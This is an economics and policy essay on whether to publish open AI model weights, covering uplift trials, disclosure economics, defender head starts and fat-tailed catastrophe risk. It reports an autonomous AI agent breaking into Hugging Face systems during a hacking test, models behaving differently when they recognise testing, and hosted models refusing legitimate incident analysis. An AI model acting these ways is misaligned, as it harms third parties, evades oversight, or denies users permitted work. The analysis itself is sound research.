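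Tests like OpenAI's can show that a competent team failed to make a model dangerous with a given amount of money and time. Attackers with better tools may succeed a year later, and the developer cannot withdraw weights it has released. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also found that many tasks in biology benchmarks no longer yield useful information about new models, although the hardest ones still do. The *Framework* warns that advanced models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, so their behavior in a test may not match their behavior in use. Even a perfect test of ability would not measure how many people will misuse the model or how much damage each will do.

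### Recorded misuse and the size of *h*

Records of actual misuse could fill that gap, but they are a poor guide to the misuse of open-weight models. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, a Japanese article on AI and biological weapons, reports that Anthropic acknowledged some users had asked its models how to make dangerous pathogens. Anthropic could see those requests because the models were hosted. If someone asks the same question of a model running on their own computer, the developer has no record of it. A count of known cases will therefore make hosted models look worse than open ones even if people misuse both equally. A request also doesn't show that anyone was harmed. Aguirre and colleagues mention that the first real cases of AI-assisted hacking have appeared, and they recommend a shared database that would link misuse of AI models to actual attacks.

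Without such data, estimates of *h* have to rely on trials, and it is unclear how well trials predict what happens outside them. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* acknowledges that trials might overstate or understate real effects. Even ordinary misuse, such as fraud and hacking, is hard to quantify.

In the running example, honest users gain $20 million in total over the next-best model, and each of the ten malicious users could do $4 million of harm a year without the release. Suppose a study had measured the uplift for fraud as precisely as Hong and colleagues measured it for laboratory work, and had found the same numbers. Suppose also that harm rises in proportion to success.

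| Uplift | Harm added by the release | Net value of the release |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 (bottom of the interval) | −$10 million | +$30 million |
| 1.42 (central estimate) | $17 million | +$3 million |
| 2.62 (top of the interval) | $65 million | −$45 million |

The interval is too wide to show whether the release does good or harm. The table also holds the number of malicious users at ten, which may be too optimistic. In Aguirre and colleagues' trial, AI helped novices most with the first steps of an attack, and they suggest it gave people the basic skills or the motivation to continue. If a model drew one new person into crime, and that person did as much harm as the others, the extra $5.7 million in harm would turn the central estimate into a loss. Trials cannot count such people, because the researchers choose who takes part.

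## Does broad access help defenders more than attackers?

Access can also benefit people other than the user. A programmer who uses a model to fix a flaw protects everyone who runs the software, and this positive externality has the opposite sign to misuse in the price rule. If a year's access lets her prevent $30,000 of damage to other people, her *h* is −$30,000. The efficient price, *c* + *h*, is then well below zero, so it would be worth paying her to use the model.

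Suppose that 1,000 of the million users in the running example are like her. Together they prevent $30 million of damage a year, which raises the net benefit of free access from $150 million to $180 million. Each malicious user could then do about $23 million of harm, up from $20 million, before access became harmful on balance. But the programmers prevent this damage only if they find the flaws before the attackers, who are using the same model.

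### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

In July 2026 more than 200 companies and other organizations signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter urging US policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open-weight models. The signatories included Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and security companies such as CrowdStrike. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the arrival of Kimi K3, which came close to the best US models, prompted the letter.

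The signatories conceded that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. If many teams have such models, more people will look for flaws and fix them. The signatories also denied that closed models are safe by default, because criminals can breach or misuse them and outsiders may not notice when they fail. If everybody relies on a few providers, one failure can affect many people.

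The argument that broad access favors defenders is most persuasive if serious attackers will get a comparable model anyway. Withholding a model then does little to hinder them, but it leaves defenders such as a volunteer who maintains a widely used program without it.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied three days later in a statement on the company's website. He agreed that open weights widen access and give customers more control, and said Anthropic had never advocated banning them. But he did not accept that broad access "necessarily helps defenders more than attackers", and thought the opposite was at least as likely. In biology, for example, he said a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defense would take years to put in place. He wanted developers to settle such questions by testing models before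 release.

Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while many of the signatories sell chips, cloud computing or software that people use with open ones. Neither document contains measurements. The tests that Amodei wants could measure how well a model attacks software, but not how long a hospital takes to install a fix, which may matter just as much.

Defenders could also get comparable models through hosted access, so the signatories need a reason why that is not enough. One reason comes from an incident in the same month, when an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, the model repository. Commey recounts that the company's staff wanted AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the commercial hosted models they tried refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff completed the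 analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the records inside the company.

The intrusion came mainly from an unreleased OpenAI model running with reduced safeguards in an internal hacking test, so keeping the model closed had not made it harmless. Still, Hugging Face recommended that hosted models keep their safeguards and that defenders have a vetted model on their own machines as a fallback. Commey suggests that providers could instead offer an emergency mode to responders whose identity they have checked. Nobody has published figures on how often hosted models refuse legitimate defensive work.

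### Lessons from publishing software flaws

Security researchers have long argued about a smaller version of this question, which is whether someone who finds a flaw should publish it. Publishing lets users protect themselves but also shows attackers where to look. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), Rescorla worked out when publishing reduces the total damage.

Suppose a well-meaning researcher finds a flaw. If she reports it, the vendor announces it together with a fix, and attackers break into the machines whose owners have not yet installed the fix. Let *A* be the cost of those break-ins. If she keeps quiet, an attacker may rediscover the flaw, with probability *p*, and exploit it secretly for a while at a cost of *B*. Eventually somebody notices, the vendor announces the flaw, and the cost *A* follows anyway. Reporting the flaw therefore reduces the expected damage only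 if

*p*(*A* + *B*) > *A*.

If the secret phase costs a quarter as much as the public one, *p* has to be above 80%.

Rescorla doubted that *p* was nearly that high. He studied 1,391 flaws from a US government database and could not rule out that people kept finding flaws in a given program at a constant rate. That would mean the program had so many flaws that two people would rarely find the same one. On the reading most favorable to publishing, it took roughly three years to find half of the flaws in a program.

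Even if attackers would eventually find every flaw, people would rather suffer the damage later than now. Rescorla calculated that, with a discount rate of 3% a year, discovery by an attacker had to be 12% more costly than discovery by a researcher for publishing to be worthwhile. He thought such a large difference unlikely, and suggested moving some effort from finding flaws to recovering from attacks.

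Ozment, a computer scientist at Cambridge, found more encouraging evidence in OpenBSD, a free operating system. People reported fewer flaws in its older code over time. A later analysis of more data confirmed the decline but showed that it began later and was slower than he had first thought. Fixing flaws may therefore leave fewer to find, at least in code that programmers have stopped changing.

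AI should raise *p*. Canann's *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, which models a contest between software vendors, their customers and a hacker, concludes that disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker's cost of searching for unknown flaws is low. AI makes that cost low. Rescorla's *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026) mentions that software maintainers already receive duplicate reports from researchers who use AI tools, which suggests that separate people now find the same flaws more often.

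If attackers would find a flaw after a month on average, Rescorla's 12% threshold falls to about 0.25%, which makes the case for finding and fixing flaws much stronger than it was in 2005. AI also raises *A*, because it helps attackers exploit a flaw soon after its announcement, but when *p* is close to 1, not disclosing the flaw only delays that harm.

A vendor also needs time to write the fix. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) studies how long a coordinating body should keep a flaw secret while the vendor works on a fix. Attackers learn of the flaw before a fix exists if the delay is too short, but the vendor has little reason to hurry if it is too long. The best deadline lies in between, and the industry has largely settled on 90 days.

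These conclusions may not carry over to AI models. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe listed factors that decide whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. According to Commey, these factors include whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether defenders can absorb it and deploy a fix.

An announcement of a software flaw usually concerns one program and comes with a fix. Releasing a model that finds flaws is more like announcing many flaws at once, in programs whose maintainers have no fixes ready. For some kinds of misuse, such as sending pensioners convincing scam letters, there is no software fix to deploy.

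### Whose access does withholding delay?

Commey's model starts from how soon attackers and defenders would each obtain the capability anyway. If a developer keeps its AI model closed, well-resourced attackers might steal the weights, train a copy on the model's answers, or wait for a foreign laboratory to release something similar. Ordinary defenders who want a substitute cannot use many of these routes.

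Commey assumes that a group still looking for a substitute has the same chance of finding one each month, however long it has been looking. Attackers find one at a rate of *λ*S a year and defenders at *λ*D, so their average waits are 1/*λ*S and 1/*λ*D years. In his illustrative baseline, the rates are 0.95 and 0.70, which gives average waits of about 13 and 17 months.

At a discount rate *ρ*, the total time that a group can expect to spend with a substitute is

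*λ* / [*ρ*(*λ* + *ρ*)].

This grows with *λ*, so restriction gives the attackers an advantage exactly when *λ*S is greater than *λ*D. With Commey's *ρ* of 35%, the attackers get 2.09 discounted years and the defenders 1.90, an advantage of a little over two months.

Releasing the weights gives the model to everybody at once, so it adds most for whoever would have waited longest. After *t* years of restriction, a group would still lack a substitute with probability e^(−*λt*). If the model is worth *q* units of capability to that group, release adds

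*q*e^(−*λt*)

on average. With *q* equal to 1 for everyone, release has added 0.39 after a year for the well-resourced attackers and 0.50 for the defenders. This supports the signatories' argument, but it leaves out opportunists, who have little skill or money and hardly any other way to get such a model. Their *λ* is close to zero, so release adds nearly the full 1.0 for them.

Release can also help well-resourced attackers more than defenders. In one of Commey's counterexamples, *λ*S is 0.2 for the attackers and *λ*D is 1.5 for the defenders, so the defenders find substitutes faster. After a year, release has added 0.82 for the attackers and 0.22 for the defenders, a ratio of 3.7 to 1. A unit of capability may also do more or less damage in an attacker's hands than it prevents in a defender's.

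If a hostile state already has an equivalent model, withholding this one does not weaken that state. Release is then worthwhile if the yearly benefit from defensive and other legitimate use, minus the yearly harm from added misuse by opportunists, exceeds the discount rate *ρ* times the one-time loss from being unable to recall the weights. For example, if release added $50 million of benefit and $10 million of harm a year, then at a 5% discount rate it would be worthwhile as long as the one-time loss was less than $800 million.

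Nobody has measured *λ*S or *λ*D. AISI's lag of four to seven months is the time between the releases of two comparable models, not the time before a particular gang or hospital can use the substitute. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 AI chips. A hospital without them may be unable to run the model on its own computers even though the weights are free, while a hostile state would have no trouble running it.

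### The defender-first window

A defender-first window gives the selected defenders a head start only if they have their protection in place before the attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If the defenders deploy protection at a rate of *μ* a year and the window lasts *τ* years, the probability of success is

[*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*S)] × [1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*S)*τ*)].

In Commey's baseline, *μ* is 2.5, so deployment takes about five months on average. A three-month window succeeds 42% of the time, and no window of any length succeeds more than 72% of the time. A two-week window, as long as Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3, would succeed 9% of the time.

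Commey also gives a case in which defenders need two years on average and attackers only three months. A one-year window then has an 11% chance of success, and lengthening it hardly helps. He therefore recommends tying public release to milestones, such as tested fixes and the number of programs they cover, because a date alone does not show that anyone is safer.

Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of inputs to his model. Open weights with safeguards were best in 43.6% of them, a defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. In the model, open weights with safeguards usually do better than minimally restricted ones because the safeguards deter some opportunists, even though skilled users can remove them.

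With wider input ranges, safeguarded weights led controlled access by only about one percentage point. With narrower ranges, the share of combinations in which minimally restricted weights were best fell to 0.5%. The size of the positive externality also made a large difference. Safeguarded weights were best in 26.8% of combinations where additional defenders contributed least to everyone's security, and in 60.4% where they contributed most.

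In a separate calculation, Commey allowed for a delay between downloading a model and using it effectively. Immediate release with safeguards did better than the defender-first window only if defenders could use the model effectively sooner than sophisticated attackers could.

### Why equal access can leave defenders no better off

Defenders may be slower than attackers because they have more steps to complete. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a race between an attacker and a defender over one to three software flaws, in week-long rounds. The attacker has to find a flaw and write a working attack, while the defender has to find the same flaw, write, test and ship a fix, and then wait for users to install it. In each round a player attempts one step, and the chance of success depends on which AI model the player has. The attacker can also take a shortcut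 by studying a shipped fix to work out what it repairs.

With Claude Opus 4.6, Landolt and colleagues put the weekly chance of finding a flaw at 22% and the chance of turning it into an attack at 14%. With Mythos Preview the chances are 31% and 26%. The defender's chances of writing and testing a fix also improve, but by less. The average number of weeks that a step takes is one divided by its weekly chance of success, so adding up the steps for a single flaw, without the attacker's shortcut, gives these averages:

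| Who has Mythos Preview | Attack ready after | Fix shipped after |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side (both have Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving both sides the new model saves the attacker 4.6 weeks and the defender only 3.0, so the attacker's lead roughly doubles. If only the defender has the new model, the fix ships a week and a half before the attack is ready. In all three cases, users take another nine weeks after the fix ships to finish installing it, since a better model doesn't make them update sooner.

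The full game gives a similar result. When both sides moved from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's losses fell only slightly, from 13.8 to 13.2, where one unit is the damage an attack does in a week when nobody has installed a fix. When the attacker stayed with Opus 4.6, the defender's losses fell to 9.5 and the frequency of attacks to 0.26. For two flaws, the developer's best policy was to give the defender the model 24 weeks before everyone else, a lead the defender did not get when the model was withheld from both sides.

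Little of this rests on direct observation. The nine weeks come from an industry estimate that software companies take 63 days on average to fix a known flaw. Landolt and colleagues got the weekly chances of success by having GPT-5.1 play five security experts and estimate the figures from published test results. They then varied the figures at random within the spread of the five answers, and a head start remained the best policy in 80 to 95% of the trials. But five characters played by one model may share the same mistakes, in which case the true uncertainty is larger. Landolt and colleagues also had no data on what a week of delay costs the developer, and the best head start gets shorter as that cost rises.

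They also assume that the attacker cannot find a substitute during the window, as if Commey's *λ*S were zero. But 24 weeks is about five and a half months, which falls within AISI's estimate of the lag between closed and open models, so attackers might well download a comparable open model before the window ended. The defender is assumed to see exactly how far the attacker has got, which favors the defender. The attacker is assumed to care only about doing damage and to ignore the cost of attacking, which probably makes the losses too high. These simplifications make the 24-week figure much less reliable than the general finding that relative ability matters more than the level both sides share.

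Delay also hurts people who have nothing to do with security. In the running example, with substitutes taken into account, honest users gain $20 million a year from the new model and malicious users do an extra $10 million of harm a year. Giving defenders six months of exclusive access would deprive honest users of about $10 million in benefits and prevent $5 million of harm during that period. The delay would be worthwhile only if the flaws fixed in those months would otherwise have caused at least another $5 million of harm. Honest users would lose less if the developer withheld only the weights and let the public use a hosted version, although malicious users could then use it too.

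### Firefox and the time it takes to install a fix

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected partners a head start by letting them use Mythos Preview before the public could. Landolt and colleagues report that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used the model to find and fix 271 flaws, about ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6.

That is a large number for one program, and it shows that a capable defender can use a head start. We can't tell from it how many attacks Mozilla prevented, because nobody knows which of the flaws attackers would have found. The case also tells us little about open release, because Mozilla had the model early. Rescorla, writing two decades after his first paper, sets it aside for that reason. He expects that in many other programs attackers with similar tools will find the same flaws and use them before the fixes reach users. He thinks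 the current situation favors attackers and may continue to do so for some time.

Holley, writing for Mozilla, is more optimistic and argues that the number of flaws is finite, so defenders with AI can eventually remove them. Rescorla accepts that this may happen. AI may also let programmers replace old code altogether. Developers recently used an Anthropic model to translate Bun, a popular programming tool, into a safer language in less than two weeks. But people cannot carefully review so much new code so quickly, and Rescorla considers it an open question whether such rewrites make software more secure.

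Finding more flaws helps only if the fixes reach users. In 2005 Rescorla noted that many machines were still vulnerable months after an announcement, and the 63-day average from a 2025 report suggests that fixing is still slow. Meanwhile, according to Landolt and colleagues, the time needed to turn a fix into a working attack has fallen from days or weeks to hours. Epoch AI found that even a downloadable model, GLM-5.3, can now do this with Firefox fixes, so every fix that Mozilla ships may temporarily increase the risk to users who update late.

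Installing fixes faster is valuable whatever developers decide about release. Rescorla pointed out in 2005 that automatic updates would strengthen the case for publishing software flaws, because they shorten the period in which attackers can exploit an announcement. The same reasoning applies to open-weight models. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks flaws found with AI and passes the serious ones to the people who can fix them. Commey notes that the announcement did not say whether fixes now arrive any sooner.

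### Why biology may be different

In cybersecurity, whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers depends mainly on how quickly defenders can get fixes installed and how soon attackers could find another model. Broad access looks best when serious attackers already have a substitute and fixes spread quickly, while giving selected defenders early access looks better when attackers have no substitute and those defenders maintain much of the software at risk. Opportunistic attackers weaken the case for broad access in both situations, because release increases their abilities more than anyone else's.

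Biological defenses take much longer to deploy. Amodei cites Operation Warp Speed, the US program to develop and deliver Covid-19 vaccines, as evidence that protection takes years even when everything goes well. Suppose that attackers need 13 months on average to find a substitute and defenders have a six-month window. By Commey's formula, the defenders succeed 83% of the time if a software fix takes 63 days on average, but 18% of the time if a vaccine takes two years.

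Broad access may also produce fewer defenders in biology. A programmer with a model can fix software that millions of people use, but few people can make or distribute a vaccine. Rescorla argues that protection against AI-assisted biological attacks will have to come largely from measures in the physical world. Governments can restrict dangerous materials, and laboratories that make genetic material to order can watch for suspicious requests. Giving another million people a model contributes little to any of these defenses, so the positive externality is probably smaller than in software.

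Physical obstacles also slow attackers down, and Rescorla thinks it is hard to say how much AI adds to the threat. Two physicists once designed a plausible nuclear weapon from published sources, but getting the nuclear material would have been much harder. Many of the ingredients for biological weapons are easier to obtain, and much of the difficulty lies in laboratory technique. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign in their trial that 2025 models helped novices with laboratory work. If later models teach laboratory technique well, attackers could benefit as soon as a developer releases the weights, while a new vaccine would still take years to reach everyone who needed it.

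## What if rare catastrophes dominate the expected harm?

A biological attack might sicken a few people or start a pandemic. Even if a pandemic is very unlikely, it could account for nearly all of the expected harm. If the harm is fat-tailed, meaning that extreme cases are likely enough to dominate the average, a seemingly reasonable estimate of *h*, such as the running example's $5 million, may be far too low.

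### How a fat tail changes *h*

The usual example of a fat-tailed distribution is a power law:

P(harm > *x*) = (*x*₀/*x*)^*α*.

Here *x*₀ is the smallest possible harm, and the tail exponent *α* sets how quickly larger harms become rarer. When the size of a harm rises tenfold, the chance of exceeding it falls a hundredfold at *α* = 2 but only tenfold at *α* = 1. For *α* above 1, the average harm is *αx*₀/(*α* − 1), which is 3*x*₀ at *α* = 1.5 and 11*x*₀ at *α* = 1.1. At *α* = 1, each tenfold range of sizes adds the same amount to the average, so the average is infinite. It is also infinite for any smaller *α*.

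Suppose that each of the ten malicious users causes one incident a year and that the smallest incident costs $1.67 million. If the exponent is 1.5, *h* is $5 million, as before.

| *α* | Median incident | Average incident (*h*) | Share of *h* from the worst one in a million | Yearly net value of free access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2.4 million | $3.3 million | 0.1% | +$167 million |
| 1.5 | $2.6 million | $5 million | 1% | +$150 million |
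| 1.1 | $3.1 million | $18 million | 28% | +$17 million |
| 1.05 | $3.2 million | $35 million | 52% | −$150 million |
| 1 | $3.3 million | infinite | – | – |

Lowering *α* from 1.5 to 1.05 hardly changes the median, but it turns free access from clearly beneficial to clearly harmful. Past incidents are a poor guide to *h* because most of them would look much the same in either case. At ten incidents a year, a one-in-a-million incident happens once in 100,000 years on average.

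Estimating *α* from the record doesn't help much. With 100 incidents recorded over ten years and a best estimate of 1.1, the 95% interval would be roughly 0.9 to 1.3. At 1.3, *h* is about $7 million, and at 0.9 it is infinite.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that fat tails are hard to avoid when people know little about a danger. His dismal theorem concerns how much people should give up today for one more guaranteed unit of consumption in the future.

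Let *C* be future consumption, with today's set to 1. Weitzman assumed that an extra unit of consumption is worth *C*^(−*η*), where *η* measures aversion to risk. With *η* = 2, an extra unit is worth four times as much to people whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much to people who have lost 99% of it. The value of a guaranteed extra unit is the average of *C*^(−*η*) over possible futures.

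He then assumed that the logarithm of *C* varies around a known average with an unknown spread. If the distribution were normal and people knew the spread, the average value would be finite, because extreme outcomes in a normal distribution are extraordinarily rare. But people have to infer the spread from *n* past observations, and no finite number of observations rules out a very large spread. Averaging over the spreads that remain possible turns the normal distribution into one with a power-law tail.

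As the fall *y* in the logarithm of consumption gets larger, its probability density shrinks like *y*^(−(*n* + *k*)), where *k* stands for the strength of prior knowledge. The value of an extra unit of consumption grows like e^(*ηy*). An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the expected value of that extra unit is infinite. More data raises *n*, so the exponential overtakes the power at a larger *y*, but the expected value remains infinite.

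This does not mean that society should spend everything it has on preventing one catastrophe. Weitzman made the answer finite by setting a floor under consumption, which he derived from how much society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction, much as governments put a value on a statistical life. In his example, civilization is worth 1,000 times consumption per person and has a 0.5% chance of ending. With *η* = 2, society should give up 83% of its consumption to remove the risk. The same formula gives 33% if civilization is worth 100 times consumption, and 98% if it is worth 10,000 times.

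So the result depends heavily on a number that nobody knows. Weitzman concluded that analysts should have to justify leaving out the tail. He later wrote that he was far more committed to these basic ideas than to the technicalities (Weitzman 2011).

### The replies of Nordhaus and Pindyck

William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known economic models of climate change, concluded in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He derived a simple version of those conditions in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). If the probability density of a very low consumption *c* is proportional to *c*^*k*, then multiplying it by the value of an extra unit of consumption, *c*^(−*η*), gives *c*^(*k* − *η*). The expected value of an extra unit is finite as long as *η* is less than *k* + 1. A fat tail therefore makes the expected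 loss infinite only if the tail is very fat or people are very averse to risk.

To estimate *k*, Nordhaus studied falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and a second set of economic disasters. His estimates ranged from about 2.3 to 4.5. Taking *k* = 3, he found that *η* would have to be at least 4, which he considered higher than people's normal aversion to risk. But with his lowest estimates of *k*, which come from the worst disasters, *η* would only have to be about 3.3, and economists' estimates of *η* go up to about 4. His data also include no disaster that threatened everyone at once, so they may be a poor guide to an engineered pandemic.

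Nordhaus also objected to the assumption that losses become infinitely bad as consumption approaches zero. That assumption would commit society to spending $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small the chance of a collision.

He suggested testing how much the tail matters by including rarer and rarer events and watching whether the answer settles down. Applied to the running example, with a cap on the harm that any one incident can do, the test gives these values of *h*:

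| Cap on one incident | *α* = 1.5 | *α* = 1.1 | *α* = 1 | *α* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $4.9 million | $9.5 million | $12 million | $80 million |
| $1 trillion | $5.0 million | $14 million | $24 million | $2.6 billion |
| $100 trillion | $5.0 million | $16 million | $32 million | $26 billion |
| None | $5.0 million | $18 million | infinite | infinite |

A cap of $100 trillion, nearly a year of the world's output, reduces *h* from infinity to $32 million at *α* = 1, and the exact cap matters fairly little. At *α* = 0.5, raising the cap a hundredfold raises *h* about tenfold. Capping losses at the value of everything at stake therefore makes *h* finite, but if the tail is fat enough, *h* still depends on that value. Weitzman made the same point about his own floor.

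Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, showed that a thin tail can justify more spending than a fat one. He compared two distributions of global warming, each with about a 10% chance of exceeding 4.5°C. The fat-tailed distribution had a 1.7% chance of exceeding 20°C, compared with 0.0045% for the thin-tailed one. But the thin-tailed distribution had a larger chance of exceeding 3°C, at 22% compared with 16%. The moderate cases outweigh the extreme ones if the value of an extra unit of consumption stops rising at some level of warming below about 10°C, the point at which people in his model lose about 90% of their consumption. A regulator who thought only about AI-assisted pandemics could similarly overlook greater total harm from fraud.

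Nordhaus also objects that the theorem concerns how bad the future might be but includes no policy that could change it. This matters for decisions about release, because a pandemic that would happen even if the developer withheld the model should not count against releasing it, however terrible.

### Why catastrophes cannot be assessed one at a time

Pindyck also noted that a society willing to give up 10% of its output to avert one catastrophe could not do the same for each of twelve, because that would take 120% of its output. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, worked out how to choose which ones to avert.

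In their simplest example, two catastrophes will each halve future consumption. With *η* = 2, society would give up 40% of its consumption to avert one of them and 60% to avert both. Averting either one costs 35%, so each project passes the usual test on its own. But once society has paid to avert the first, averting the second is worth only 33% of what remains and still costs 35%, so society does best to avert only one.

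The threat of one catastrophe also makes it more valuable to avert another. If there were only one in the example, society would give up 33% to avert it rather than 40%, because the second catastrophe leaves people poorer and makes each further loss hurt more. Dealing with the worst danger first isn't always best either. Martin and Pindyck construct a case with three catastrophes in which, if society can avert only one, the first is the best choice, but the best policy overall is to avert the second and third and leave the first.

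They then put rough numbers, which they describe as speculative, on seven dangers. They assumed that a bioterrorist attack has about a 4% chance of happening each year and that preventing such attacks would permanently cost 3% of consumption. Considered alone, prevention was worth more than it cost, but the best combination of policies included it only when *η* was 2. When *η* was 4, the best combination excluded it and added preventing a climate catastrophe.

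Withholding the model in the running example costs honest users $200 million a year, which is far too little to noticeably affect world consumption. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis works for a decision of that size. It could fail for many small restrictions considered separately, or for a ban on all advanced open-weight models if the ban cost several percent of world output.

### Jones on growth and existential risk

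Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) how large a risk of human extinction would be worth taking for faster economic growth. In his thought experiment, AI raises growth to 10% a year but has a one-time chance *δ* of killing everyone. Let *V*₀ be the value of future life without AI and *V*₁ its value with AI if nothing goes wrong. Developing AI is worthwhile if (1 − *δ*)*V*₁ is greater than *V*₀, so the largest acceptable risk is

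*δ** = 1 − *V*₀/*V*₁.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) reviews results showing that people should accept an existential risk of up to 33% if each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. If *η* is 2 or 3, the limit drops to 2% or less, because people who are already rich gain little from more consumption and would lose their lives in a catastrophe. But if AI also halves death rates by curing diseases, even people with an *η* of 3 should accept a risk of about 25%, because only their total risk of death matters to them, whether from AI or from other causes.

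These limits depend on the alternative to AI. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, an extension of the model on the Effective Altruism Forum, lets society pause to work on safety and allows for growth without AI. That growth raises *V*₀, which weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

In his later work, Jones takes the development of AI for granted and asks what share *s* of income society should spend on making it safer. The best share satisfies

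*s*/(1 − *s*) = *ε* × *δ* × *v*.

Here *ε* is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%, *δ* is the risk that remains, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. Jones starts with cautious values of 0.01 for *ε*, 1% for *δ* and 180 for *v*. The figure for *v* follows from a standard official value of $10 million per American life. The product is 1.8%, so society should spend almost 2% of its income on reducing the risk.

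In his full model, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk is 15.8% of GDP at the baseline values. Across 10 million simulations with varied inputs, the average was about 8%, and the amount was at least 1% in 65% of simulations. These figures exclude the welfare of future generations. But in a third of the simulations, the best amount was zero, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

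Jones counts misuse by "bad actors" as one source of extinction risk and an uncontrollable AI as another. His formulas apply to both, since a person who dies loses the same years of life either way. They also extend to catastrophes that kill only some people. When risks are small, a 1% chance of a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity adds about 0.1 percentage points to each person's risk of death.

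The acceptable risks from the 2024 paper apply less well to publishing model weights. Jones compares having AI with not having it, but a provider can deliver most of a model's benefits by hosting it without publishing the weights. The extra risk of publishing should therefore be weighed against only the extra benefits. A society willing to accept a 2% risk for everything AI offers should accept a much smaller risk for those extra benefits.

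Spending may also be less effective against misuse than against loss of control. A laboratory that makes its own model less likely to escape control reduces that risk directly, whereas withholding the model from attackers achieves little if they can get another. In Jones's baseline, spending nothing becomes the best policy if spending is only a fifth as effective as assumed. Measures such as faster vaccine production avoid this problem because they work whichever model an attacker uses.

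### The value of waiting

Suppose there is an 80% chance that publishing the weights in the running example would gain $150 million a year, and a 20% chance that *h* is really $70 million, in which case publishing would lose $500 million a year. The average gain is $20 million a year, which is worth $400 million at a discount rate of 5%, so publication passes the break-even test.

Suppose that a year of research would reveal which case is true. The developer could wait and publish only if the model turned out to be safe. That policy gains an average of $120 million a year, starting a year from now, and is worth about $2.3 billion today, almost six times as much as publishing at once.

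Waiting is better because nobody can recall the weights once they are released. If the developer could withdraw the model after finding it dangerous, immediate release would be slightly better, because society would also gain the average $20 million in the first year. If the danger could be discovered only through use, the developer would learn nothing by waiting a year.

Acemoglu and Lensman's advice to adopt a dangerous technology slowly depends on their assumption that people learn about it over time, whether or not anyone uses it. Joshua Gans (2024) assumed instead that people learn by using it. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) reports that he found this can justify faster adoption, provided that adoption is reversible.

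Hosted access meets that condition, but downloadable weights do not, because much of what people learned from a release would come too late to act on. Together, the two results support hosting a model early and publishing its weights late, if at all. Hosted use is still an imperfect test, because it doesn't show what people would do after removing the safeguards.

Guerreiro and colleagues study a developer that releases a model to a limited group before deciding whether to release it more widely. They cite Project Glasswing as an example. A limited release works well for finding faults that show up in ordinary use, but rare misuse is harder to catch. If ten users in a million are malicious, a random group of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none, and a group of vetted partners is even less likely to include one. To test for rare misuse, the developer would have to hire people to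 act as attackers.

Waiting is also valuable only while it keeps the capability from attackers. If they will have an equivalent open model in four to seven months, which was AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking ability, a year's delay loses much of its value. Delay can also do irreversible harm. Withheld weights can be released later, but that won't help a patient who has died waiting for an AI-designed drug. Weitzman and Pindyck both note that climate policy faces a similar problem, since greenhouse gases are hard to remove but money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered either.

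### The case against letting the tail decide

Weitzman asked whether his principle would "freeze all progress" if people took it too literally. The running example shows how easily it could. Free access is worth $150 million a year in that example, but if it also added a yearly chance of 1.5 in a million of a pandemic costing $100 trillion, the expected harm would cancel the benefit. No laboratory trial or survey of experts can distinguish such a probability from one ten times smaller. Opponents of the release could therefore suggest three in a million and supporters one in a million, and neither side could prove the other wrong.

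The same arithmetic can favor release. If broad access added 1.5 in a million to the chance that somebody would stop such a pandemic, its value would double to $300 million. Martin and Pindyck's method covers rare windfalls of this kind as well as catastrophes. Restriction could also increase the risk that a few companies or governments gain lasting control over everyone else. Jones describes work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggesting that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to endanger itself but too poor to spend enough on protection. In that case, faster growth might reduce the total risk by shortening the dangerous period.

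Counting future generations makes the problem worse. Shulman and Thornley argue that one prominent argument for longtermism, which gives great weight to the people who may live in the distant future, would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today. They think democratic governments cannot base policy on that argument. In their view, ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes, without requiring such sacrifices.

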